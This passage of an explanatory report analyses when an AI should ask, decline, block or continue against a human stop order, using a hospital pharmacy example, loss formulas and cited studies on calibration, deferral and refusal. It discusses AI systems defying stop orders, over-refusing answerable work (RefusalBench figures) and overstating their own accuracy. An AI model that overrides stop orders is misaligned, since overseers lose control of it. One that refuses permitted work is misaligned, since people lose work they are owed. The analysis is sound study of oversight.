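The damage from a wrong decision also differs. On average, it equals (G + L) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. That distance is about two percentage points in both of these cases. If an order has a 3% chance of being a slip and the AI fails to ask, the hospital loses 3 − 0.97, or about 2 points. If the AI continues against a stop order when its true chance of being right is 97%, the hospital loses 297 − 97 = 200 points.

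Failures to ask can add up to as much harm as refusals to stop, because an AI reads far more routine orders than stop orders. The 1,020 points lost above equal the damage from about ten refusals by the AI that claims certainty and is right 98% of the time. Failures to ask are also harder to notice, since an order the AI passes without comment looks like any other, while everyone in the dispensary knows when it defies a stop order. A hospital that doesn't trust the AI's small probabilities can easily guard against these failures by having it ask about every order of a certain kind, such as any opioid dose for a child above the standard table.

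### The average loss from a small bias

A designer can use the margin to find when refusing stops being worthwhile, but not how much is lost to a smaller bias. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove a general formula for that loss in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. Miscalibration causes a loss only when it changes the decision. When it does, the loss is the sum of the benefit and the harm, multiplied by the distance between the true frequency and the threshold, as in the two examples above.

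Integrating this formula gives the average loss from a small constant bias. (The integration is done here.) An AI that overstates its confidence by b refuses whenever the true probability is above t − b, where t is the threshold. The wrong decisions are therefore the cases between t − b and t. Let f be the density of cases at the threshold, meaning the share of cases per unit of probability. About f × b of all cases fall in that range, and their average distance from the threshold is b/2. The expected loss per case is

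(G + L) × f × b²/2

An AI that understates by b has the same expected loss as one that overstates by b, but its loss comes from the cases between t and t + b. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that in a similar choice between acting and asking, expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so f is 1. A one-point bias then loses 0.01 points per case if the AI blocks, and 0.5 points per case if it continues against stop orders.

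The required calibration tightens more slowly when measured by average loss than by the margin. Between blocking and continuing, 1 + K rises from 2 to 100, so the margin falls by a factor of 50, from 50 points to 1. The bias that causes a given average loss falls only by a factor of the square root of 50, or about 7. If the hospital accepts an average loss of 0.25 points per case, it can tolerate a bias of 5 points in an AI that blocks and 0.7 points in one that continues.

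The total loss scales with the square of the bias because halving the bias halves both the number of cases the AI decides wrongly and the average loss in each. The average loss falls because the remaining errors are in cases closer to a toss-up. Most other cases are too far from the threshold for a small bias to matter. The margin, by contrast, concerns only whether the best refusals are good enough.

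This gentler scaling is less reassuring than it looks, because there is also less to gain at the higher level. With the same even spread of cases, a perfectly calibrated AI gains 25 points per case from its authority to block, but only 0.5 from its authority to continue, which it should hardly ever use. A one-point bias reduces the first gain by 0.01 points and eliminates the second. As a share of the benefit, the loss is the square of the ratio of bias to margin. A hospital that wants to keep three-quarters of the benefit of any authority must therefore hold the bias to half the margin, so the allowable bias shrinks in proportion to the margin.

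The formula also depends on how the cases are distributed. Hu and Wu (2024) prove in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest loss miscalibration can cause is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. For a particular decision, the loss can be zero. In their example, a forecaster says 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not makes the same choices as with calibrated forecasts.

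When cases bunch at the threshold, the loss grows in proportion to the bias. Suppose every order that might call for a block has a 49% chance of being bad and the AI says 51%. The AI blocks them all and loses 200 × 0.01 = 2 points on each. With an even spread, the same two-percentage-point bias would lose 0.04 points per case, a fiftieth as much. Assuming an even spread probably understates the loss for an AI that must decide mainly in cases where it and a human disagree.

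Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their formula on six pretrained language models and 14 hate speech detection datasets. The formula predicted well how much recalibration would improve each model's decisions (squared correlation 0.88), while ECE predicted this very poorly. They also proved that, if higher reports always mean higher true frequencies, moving the threshold removes as much of the loss from miscalibration as recalibration does. An operator who knows that the AI overstates by two points can therefore require a report of 52% before it blocks. With the same correction, continuing against a stop order would require a report of 101%, so the operator can only withdraw that authority.

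### Can designers add doubt as a precaution?

An operator usually knows neither the exact size of the error nor its direction. Rothblum and Yona look for the threshold with the best worst-case result when the stated probabilities may be off by up to α. If the ordinary threshold is more than α from both 0 and 1, it remains the best choice. If it is within α of either end, the best threshold moves towards that end, and within α/2 it reaches the end, so the rule becomes "always" or "never".

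In the pharmacy example, a possible error of two points doesn't change the thresholds for declining and blocking under their theorem. But the AI should ask about every order, no matter how small a risk it reports, and should never continue against a stop order, no matter how sure it says it is. If the possible error is 20 points, the AI should also decline every order, since the 9% threshold is less than 10 points from zero. A hospital probably wouldn't accept that. The rule is based on the worst case, regardless of how likely that case is. In tests on data from patients with brain injuries, Rothblum and Yona found that assuming too large an error lost much of the model's benefit.

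A designer might instead make the AI less certain, which makes it less useful, as mentioned earlier. In the simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer knows how much an act is worth to customers in general, and the robot gets a noisy signal of what it is worth to the customer it serves. The designer can make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants by exaggerating the noise. The value to the customer peaks when the robot's uncertainty equals that of the true posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives for the signal it received.

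Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied the number of actions the robot could choose from. With more actions, the designer had to give up more value to secure the same incentive to defer. A robot with one possible action only has to decide whether to propose it, but a robot with many must also work out which one the customer would like best, and it does this badly if it discounts its evidence. A pharmacy AI that doubts everything it has read might wait for approval every time and still propose the wrong dose. The researchers conclude that overconfident agents will be difficult to correct and underconfident ones ineffective.

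### How many refusals does it take to prove it?

An AI's error rate may be within the tolerated margin even if no one can show that it is. Suppose inspectors check n independent refusals and find no errors. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, the probability of this result would be 0.99 to the power of n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Inspectors therefore need about 300 refusals, all correct, to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong. To conclude that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong, they need about 3,000.

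Engineers call this zero-failure testing, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to software that sorts cases into two classes. Drug-safety staff use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients in a trial had a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

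The amount of evidence needed rises steeply with authority. By the same calculation, one flawless case would be enough for asking and two for declining. Blocking when K is 1 requires only that the AI be right more than half the time, which five flawless blocks would show. Continuing against a stop order would take 299 flawless cases.

An AI must be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. One that is wrong in 1 of every 200 refusals is within the one-point margin, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 refusals without an error. If the inspectors allow one error, they need about 470 refusals for equally strong evidence. Someone must also find out whether each refused order really was bad.

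Real disputes are too rare for this. If a hospital's AI defied a stop order once a week, 300 cases would take almost six years and 3,000 would take 58, and the hospital would bear the harm of any mistakes along the way. Developers would have to rely mostly on simulated cases, which count as evidence only if they resemble the real ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that tests of an AI system must include all the important inputs it will meet, in proportion to how often they occur. The simulated cases would therefore have to be disputes in which a competent human has just ordered the AI to stop, with sound and mistaken orders in the same proportions as in a real hospital. A general test of medical knowledge would be no substitute. More broadly, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average benchmark accuracy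 measures a system's capability, not how dependably it works over a stated period under stated conditions.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, shows that such proof is hard to obtain even at much looser limits. Eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions from two collections and stated their confidence. For each of the 22 model-collection pairs, Shen used 200 questions to look for a stated confidence level above which the model could answer alone, with 95% statistical confidence that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three pairs passed, and none passed at a limit of 10%. The best model later got only about 8% of its answers wrong on the science questions, so it probably met the 10% limit, but 200 questions were too few to prove it.

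### When conditions change

A record of flawless refusals is evidence only about similar cases. When Shen reused confidence levels chosen on the science questions for questions about common misconceptions, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Even the smallest excess is larger than the whole margin for continuing against a stop order.

Calibration can fail when the population changes, even if the task stays the same. Rothblum and Yona trained a model to predict deaths after brain injury, but its inputs did not include whether a patient had suffered from a lack of oxygen. It was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had, and at some treatment thresholds it was worse for them than using no model at all. The pharmacy AI that doesn't account for opioid tolerance could fail in the same way. It might make 300 correct refusals on a surgical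 ward, where few children have taken opioids for months, and then be wrong about most of the high doses it questions in palliative care.

Incentives can also change how accurate an AI is at a given level of stated confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) compared the confidence an AI stated on mathematics questions when it was simply asked and when it was playing a game that rewarded it for being given the task. Among reports of 90% or more, average stated confidence was nearly the same in both settings, but accuracy was 86.8% when the AI was simply asked and 74.0% in the game. If those answers had been refusals with a loss ratio of 4, the threshold would have been 80%, so the same report would have justified refusing in the first setting but not in the game.

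Testing may also miss an entire type of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding when developers have tested enough, based on the chance that the next session produces a new type of failure. This probability is a useful addition to the overall error rate because developers can correct or guard against the failures they know about. But the method relies on independent test inputs drawn one after another, so it too gives developers little information about a ward unlike any in the tests.

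### When many copies share an error

Refusals are not independent tests if many copies of one AI share a flaw. Suppose ten hospitals run the same pharmacy AI and report 30 flawless refusals each. If the 300 refusals are independent, the hospitals can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the AI's refusals are wrong. But suppose each hospital's refusals all concern one kind of order, a different kind at each hospital, and the AI judges each kind either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The hospitals have then run only ten independent tests, and can conclude at the same confidence only that the AI is wrong about fewer than 26% of such kinds of order.

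A flaw shared by every copy of an AI doesn't change the average number of wrongful refusals, but refusals that happen together often do more total harm than the same number spread out. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of refusing wrongly, the average is ten wrongful refusals, whether the copies fail independently or all fail together 1% of the time. When one hospital's AI wrongly locks away its morphine, a nurse can get some from another hospital, unless every hospital in the region runs the same AI and they all lock it away on the same night. If that made each wrongful refusal ten times as harmful, the loss ratio would rise from 99 to 990. The margin would shrink from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, and proving that the AI was within it would take about 3,000 independent refusals.

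## Why can a well-calibrated AI still refuse at the wrong times?

An AI's stated probabilities can match observed frequencies across all the orders it reads, and it can still refuse at the wrong times. First, it refuses only when it disagrees with a human, and such disagreements are a small and unusual part of the record. Second, the probability that an order is wrong does not determine whether refusing it would help.

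### Accuracy when the AI and the human disagree

Suppose an AI and a physician each judge whether 10,000 orders are sound. The AI is right 99% of the time, the physician 95%, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the physician wrong on 495 orders, and the reverse is true on 95. The AI is therefore right in 84% of their 590 disagreements.

| AI's accuracy | Human's accuracy | Share of cases in dispute | AI right in disputes |
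|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 5.9% | 16% |

Raising both accuracies from 95% to 99% makes disputes rarer, but the AI still wins only half of them. (This arithmetic, like the other worked examples below, was done for this report.)

If the AI states 99% confidence on every order, it is perfectly calibrated over the 10,000 orders. But it is right on 99.95% of the orders where the physician agrees with it and on only 84% of those where the physician disagrees. If it refused whenever they disagreed, about one refusal in six would be wrong.

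The odds condition for the off-switch game gives the same figure. The AI's odds of being right are 99 to 1 before it hears the physician, and the physician's odds of being right are 19 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 5.2 to 1, so the AI's final confidence should be 84%. An AI that makes this correction and one that doesn't can both have zero calibration error over all orders, so an overall test can't distinguish them.

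Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show how little calibration guarantees here. They consider fixed rules that turn two parties' calibrated probabilities into one verdict. A rule is certain to do at least as well as the less accurate party only if it essentially always follows the same party. Following whoever is more confident fails this test, as an invented set of 150 orders shows:

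| AI's confidence | Human's confidence | Verdicts | Orders | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Agree | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 60% | Disagree | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60% | 90% | Disagree | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | Agree | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The AI and the human are both perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 120 orders, but following whichever is more confident gets only 110 right. When the AI is 90% sure, it is right 90% of the time overall but wrong every time the human disagrees.

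The theorem has one exception, which is when a calibrated party is completely certain. Nobody else's opinion can then change the odds, so following that party is safe. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Without complete certainty, a guarantee requires data on how the two parties' judgments relate to each other and to the outcomes.

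### When both make the same mistakes

The AI's and the physician's errors are rarely independent, because the two often read the same chart. In the first example, the AI makes 100 mistakes and the physician 500. If their errors were independent, they would share 5. If they shared 50, they would disagree on 500 orders and the AI would be right in 90% of those. If the physician made all 100 of the AI's mistakes too, the AI would be right in every disagreement. Overlap raises the share of disagreements in which the more accurate party is right, but it also leaves more errors that neither catches. Between equally accurate parties, that share stays at half regardless of overlap.

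For the AI to be right in 99% of disputes, at least 96 of its 100 mistakes would have to be ones the physician also makes. But the pharmacy AI that doesn't know about opioid tolerance makes most of its mistakes on orders the physician gets right, because it lacks a concept the physician has. Its overall record in disputes could hide this, so a hospital should check its record separately for each type of order.

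Shared evidence also makes it harder for an AI to judge how much weight to give an order. The usual update multiplies the AI's odds by a factor based on the human's track record, which assumes that their errors are independent given the truth. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested such an update on photographs that both people and a classifier had labelled. Across versions of the classifier with different calibration, the best-calibrated one never gave the best combined predictions, because the update counted the shared evidence twice. In a second test, a simulated human saw only a patient's age, sex and the location of a skin lesion, while the classifier saw only the image. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combined predictions in that test.

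*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives one measure of how much human and AI errors overlap in practice. GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the majority vote of a few lay people was correct on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. By subtraction, when exactly one side was right, it was the model about three-quarters of the time, compared with 69% if the errors had been independent.

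The study then used calibrated confidence to decide whose answer to take. The best method reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The 8.9% was worth finding, but the model's confidence did not identify it. On transcripts used to test whether the model could spot a deceptive AI, recalibration cut the error of one confidence score from 0.255 to 0.052. Its AUROC stayed at 0.51, so the score barely separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Experts might have done better than lay people, and a stronger model would have made different mistakes.

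### How to measure it

A hospital that wants to know whether its AI refuses well should look up what happened in past disputes and, for those cases alone, compare the AI's stated confidence with how often it was right. If 5.9% of orders lead to disputes, collecting 300 disputes would take about 5,100 orders.

Someone also has to establish who was right when an AI and a person disagree. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* describes a careful way to do this with an AI that reads eye scans for signs of active macular degeneration. Three senior retina specialists regraded every case in which the AI and the treating clinicians had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They judged each case first from the current scan, then with earlier scans, and finally with the full clinical record. The last step matters because a clinician may have been right for reasons that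 no scan shows. The specialists also regraded 25 cases in which the AI and the clinicians had agreed, to check consistency.

Without such regrading, the AI's accuracy in disputes can remain uncertain. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a first diagnosis and then saw the AI's. The two differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were correct in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in 33. The AI must have been wrong in those 33 cases, but the totals don't show how often it was right in the remaining 71. Its accuracy in disputes was therefore between 76% and 90%. If the loss ratio were 5, the refusal threshold would be 83%, and the AI's accuracy could be above or below it.

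### Abstaining and handing over

Even a probability that is right in every dispute may not answer the question the AI faces. The classic rule for when a classifier should withhold its answer comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. In the general form that *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives, the classifier abstains if

expected loss of its own answer ≥ c

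where c is a fixed price for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 1 and a right one loses nothing, the expected loss is the probability of being wrong. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

Chow's rule ignores what happens after the classifier abstains. Learning to defer, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, helped to establish, takes into account how good the other party is. With a price for asking included, the AI hands the case over if

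expected loss of the other party's answer + c < expected loss of its own answer

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that this is the best rule for a classifier that can pass cases to a second, more expensive one. The two rules can disagree in both directions. In the table, abstaining has a price of 0.2 and asking a price of 0.05:

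| Order | AI right | Physician right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | Abstain | Hand over |
| B | 70% | 60% | Abstain | Decide alone |
| C | 90% | 99% | Decide alone | Hand over |

The AI is equally unsure about orders A and B, but the physician can help only with A. The AI is fairly sure about order C but should still hand it over to the physician.

If the physician never erred, her expected loss would be zero and the two formulas would match except at an exact tie. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the AI's own confidence is enough if the other party is equally reliable on every case. Relying on confidence alone can fail if the other party is a specialist who does well on some cases and badly on others, or if some cases are so noisy that neither party can do better than chance.

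The AI may also not know which cases the human is good at. Suppose it is 80% likely to be right about an order. The physician is 95% likely to be right if she has met the patient and 60% if she hasn't, and she has met half of them. Her average is 77.5%, so an AI that can't tell which patients she has met decides every case itself. Leaving her the patients she has met would have raised accuracy by 7.5 points. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that whatever decides who acts must be able to identify the cases in which each party is better. This is generally impossible if the human relies on information the decider cannot observe, even when both parties are well calibrated. In this example, the AI could ask the physician whether she has met the patient.

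The same problem affects refusals. Suppose an AI accurately estimates that each of two morphine orders has a 60% chance of being a tenfold overdose entered by mistake. As before, blocking a mistaken order gains 100 points and blocking a correct one loses 100, so blocking the first order is worth 60 − 40 = 20 points on average. The second order is for an infusion pump that already rejects nine in ten such overdoses, so blocking a mistaken order gains only 10 points on average. Blocking the second order is therefore worth 6 − 40 = −34 points, and the refusal threshold rises from 50% to 91%. An AI that still used the 50% threshold would wrongly refuse the second order, even though its 60% estimate is accurate.

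### Replaying an agent to test each choice

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an overseer loses by relying on the probability of failure. The agents were small language models doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At a given point, a controller could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert planner, or quit. Success scored 1, failure −1, and quitting 0. A handoff subtracted 0.05 from the score, and each further step subtracted 0.01.

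An ordinary log shows only the result of the choice that was made. To find the results of the other choices, the researchers replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point and checked that every step matched the original. They then let the agent continue in one copy, handed over to the expert in another, and recorded the utility of each. A controller's regret is the utility of the best available choice minus the utility of the one it made. The controllers learned from these branches, but in use they saw only the history so far and had to choose once.

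Suppose that at two different points in a task, the agent has an 82% chance of failing. At one, the expert can still finish the task, so the controller should hand it to the expert. At the other, the expert would fail too, perhaps because the agent has already done something irreversible, so the controller should quit. A score that predicts only whether the agent will fail is the same at both points.

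Zhang and colleagues trained several scores on the same 26 features with the same learning algorithm, and chose two thresholds for each in the same way. Only the training target changed:

| Training target | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Utility of handing over minus utility of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
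| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |

Predicting the utility of the intervention instead of failure removed about four-fifths of the regret. Predicting the difference between the utilities of continuing and handing over did slightly worse, probably because the difference doesn't show when to quit, which is best only if both other options are bad. A controller that estimated the two utilities separately had a regret of 0.069.

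The failure score was a reasonable forecast, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06 in the researchers' standard setup. But among the points where it exceeded 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, and the two kinds of points were mixed together all along the scale.

### Why recalibration did not help

The researchers also recalibrated the agent's self-reported confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve from scores to observed frequencies. This cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. They chose new thresholds for the recalibrated score, and its regret was 0.318 both before and after. (This test pooled all the runs, so 0.318 is not comparable with the regrets in the table.)

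The recalibration curve T is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of the scores. For any threshold t, T(score) > T(t) exactly when score > t. Suppose three decision points have scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and recalibration changes these to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 separated the first point from the other two before recalibration, and a threshold of 0.2 does so afterwards. If the controller should hand over at the first and third points but not at the second, no single threshold can produce that result before or after recalibration.

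Some recalibration methods change how cases are ranked. Isotonic regression fits a step function, so it gives neighbouring cases the same score. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the failure score, regret rose from 0.358 to 0.462, because the controller could no longer tell apart some cases it had treated differently before.

### Does the gain survive in use?

Controllers then ran live on 300 unseen tasks, with the language model GPT-5.4 in place of the expert planner. A controller that relied on the failure score handed over in 48% of tasks and succeeded in 37%. One trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over in 35% and succeeded in 45%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of only 40%.

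The better controller's average utility was 0.020, compared with −0.146 for the one based on failure. But the better controller barely beat quitting after the first step, which would have given −0.010. The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from quitting hopeless tasks sooner.

Gains were much smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was a second attempt by the same model, it fell from 0.423 to 0.394 and from 0.436 to 0.417, though the second drop could be due to chance. Timing a weak intervention well helps little. When the researchers replaced the second attempt with the correct answer, the advantage on the first benchmark grew from 0.028 to 0.127. On the second, it grew only from 0.043 to 0.052, which suggests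 that the failure score was already nearly good enough there.

The study is about handing tasks over, whereas an AI that refuses an order keeps a decision that a human wanted to make. The AI needs to compare the available choices in both cases, but the size of the gain may differ. A hospital also can't replay a real dispute, because it can't give the same child both doses. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) offers a partial substitute for decisions about when to ask for help. The agent asks when the estimated probability that help would improve its answer is high enough. It also asks at random in a small share of the remaining cases, because an agent that never asks can't learn when it should have. Asking a few extra questions is a reasonable way to get this information, but defying stop orders at random would not be.

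Intervening can also do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, found that interruptions sometimes derailed agents that had been reasoning correctly, so even perfect prediction of failure would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts so that the alarm doesn't get credit for a retry that succeeds by luck.

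### What calibration still contributes

Zhang and colleagues could choose new thresholds after recalibration because they had outcomes to base them on. Calibration matters more when an operator calculates the threshold in advance from known harms and benefits. In Zhang and colleagues' test with correct answers, for example, a right answer was worth 1, a wrong one lost 0.5, and asking for help lost 0.1. If p is the probability of failure, continuing is worth 1 − 1.5p on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the agent should ask whenever p exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7%. An agent that reports 5% when the true figure is 10% will wrongly continue, even if it ranks every case correctly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* makes the same point about Chow's rule, which no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions if the probabilities are inaccurate.

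If an AI uses a single fixed threshold for refusing, its probabilities need to be accurate only near that threshold. They need to be accurate over a wider range if the operator wants to use the same AI at several levels of authority, or if the operator's estimate of the harm may change. That wider accuracy lets the operator move the threshold without collecting new outcomes. This is most useful when the AI has authority to continue against a stop order, because those disputes are too rare to set the threshold by trial and error.

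A fixed threshold for refusing also requires the AI to be calibrated on disputes specifically. In the first example, suppose a wrongful refusal does nine times as much harm as a rightful one does good, so the threshold is 90%. The AI that states 99% on every order passes it in all 590 disputes. If a rightful refusal is worth 100 points, the AI's rightful refusals gain 49,500 points and its wrongful ones lose 85,500. If the hospital had recalibrated the AI on past disputes, the AI would have stated 84% in each of them and obeyed.

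## How well do language models judge when to act, ask or refuse?

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that sufficiently large language models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when suitably prompted, and could to some extent assess whether their own claims were valid. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 study also found that training on human feedback, which helps turn a raw model into an assistant, can make a model's stated confidence less reliable and more inflated. Newer experiments let models act on their confidence by carrying out a decision or handing it to someone else.

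### Acting or asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions: whether guests kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model predicted what the human had decided, then chose whether to act on its prediction or ask the human.

Suppose a wrong action loses E, a question loses A, and a correct action loses nothing. A model that is right with probability p loses (1 − p) × E on average by acting, so it should ask whenever

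p < 1 − A/E

If a question counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 4, a model should act without asking only if it is at least 75% sure that it is right. A model that is right 70% of the time loses an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 by acting and 1 by asking, so it should ask. At 80%, it loses only 0.8 by acting, so it should act. By the same rule, the pharmacy AI, with its 1% threshold for asking, should prepare a dose without asking only if it is at least 99% sure that the order is sound.

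To find the threshold each model used in practice, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave it hints of known accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They fitted a straight line to how often the model asked at different accuracies, and took the point where the line crossed 50% as its implicit threshold. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, shows how many times worse an error would have to be than a question for that threshold to be the best one.

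| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would ask more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompts in this test did not mention costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get an AI that asks far less often. Size did not predict the threshold, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. All eight models are small or dated by the standards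 of late 2026, so the numbers may not apply to current systems.

The six models tested were more consistent about moral dilemmas. When deciding whom a self-driving car should save, they asked in at least 68% of cases, and the hints made little difference.

### Errors that cancel in the average

The study also estimated each model's sense of its own accuracy. The researchers removed the accuracy hint from the prompt, measured how often the model asked, and found the hinted accuracy at which it had asked equally often. This measure is indirect because a model may not treat its own sense of accuracy the way it treats a figure in the prompt. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

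GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

An invented example shows why the average is misleading. A model is right on 90% of loans and 60% of comments, but it estimates its accuracy as 60% on loans and 90% on comments. Over equal numbers of each, its estimated and actual accuracy are both 75%. If the threshold for acting is also 75%, the model asks about every loan when it should act, and acts on every comment when it should ask.

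A model that overestimates its accuracy by 27 points underestimates its risk of error by the same amount. Underestimating that risk by 1 point can be enough to keep the pharmacy AI from asking. This is another reason to check calibration separately for each kind of order.

### Telling a model what its mistakes cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, and counted a choice as correct if it was the better one given the accuracy in the hint. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 64.7% of the time with minimal reasoning and without being told the ratio. Telling it the ratio raised this to 75.8%, more reasoning alone raised it to 73.2%, and the two together raised it to 87.1%.

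Qwen3.5-9B improved only with both. It scored 62.0% at first, 63.9% with the cost, 61.9% with reasoning and 78.8% with the combination. Reasoning alone made Qwen more accurate but also less inclined to ask, so it acted too often. (The reasoning tests used 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 in the others, so their results are less precise.)

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the penalty for asking. The trained model chose correctly in almost every case, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

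When the researchers removed the hint, the model's score fell to about 84% on the two datasets they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, that tended to be too high. Any figure in that range leads to asking at a cost ratio of 50, where the threshold is 98%, and to acting at a ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%. The estimate matters most at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at that ratio.

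Models can therefore learn the decision rule without learning how likely they are to be right. An operator could give the model its measured accuracy on each kind of case. This is practical for routine loans but much harder for rare disputes over a stop order.

### Declining when the evidence is inadequate

An AI should sometimes decline a task because it lacks the information to do it properly. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 30 models could recognise this when answering questions from supplied documents. The researchers took 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly and introduced flaws such as contradictions, missing facts and false premises. Some flaws were mild enough that a careful reader could still answer. For the rest, the model had to refuse and give the right reason.

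Claude 4 Sonnet was the best model on questions with a single document, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. On questions with ten passages, its rate was 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47.4%.

Models that missed fewer flaws generally refused more questions they could have answered. On single documents, GPT-4o wrongly answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions but refused 62.8% of the answerable ones. The smaller o4-mini wrongly answered 21.5% and wrongly refused 17.8%. Which model is better depends on the loss ratio. GPT-4o's high refusal rate might suit an AI whose refusals only send a pharmacist back to the chart, but it would be intolerable in an AI whose refusals lock the order.

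Models also tended to report missing information when the flaw was something else. They were especially poor at identifying when a document was less detailed than the question required. The best model identified this flaw 31.1% of the time. A correct refusal can lose much of its value if the reason given is wrong. If a pharmacy AI reports a missing allergy record when the real problem is two conflicting entries for the patient's weight, the physician will look in the wrong place.

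In a further test, each model chose one of five confidence levels for its answer or refusal. Even the best calibrated model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.286. When it chose the top level, which the researchers counted as 95% confidence, it was right 68.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the worst ECE, 0.546, and its top-level responses were right only 40.6% of the time. Models chose the top level for 73% to 99% of their responses, so the operator would have had few lower-confidence responses to treat with more suspicion.

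Refusals were somewhat better calibrated than answers, with ECEs of 0.226 to 0.519 compared with 0.406 to 0.580. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra tokens to think improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. The type of training made a larger difference. In the open OLMo-2 models, training on pairs of better and worse responses produced better refusals than training on example responses alone, at every size tested.

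### Are newer models better calibrated?

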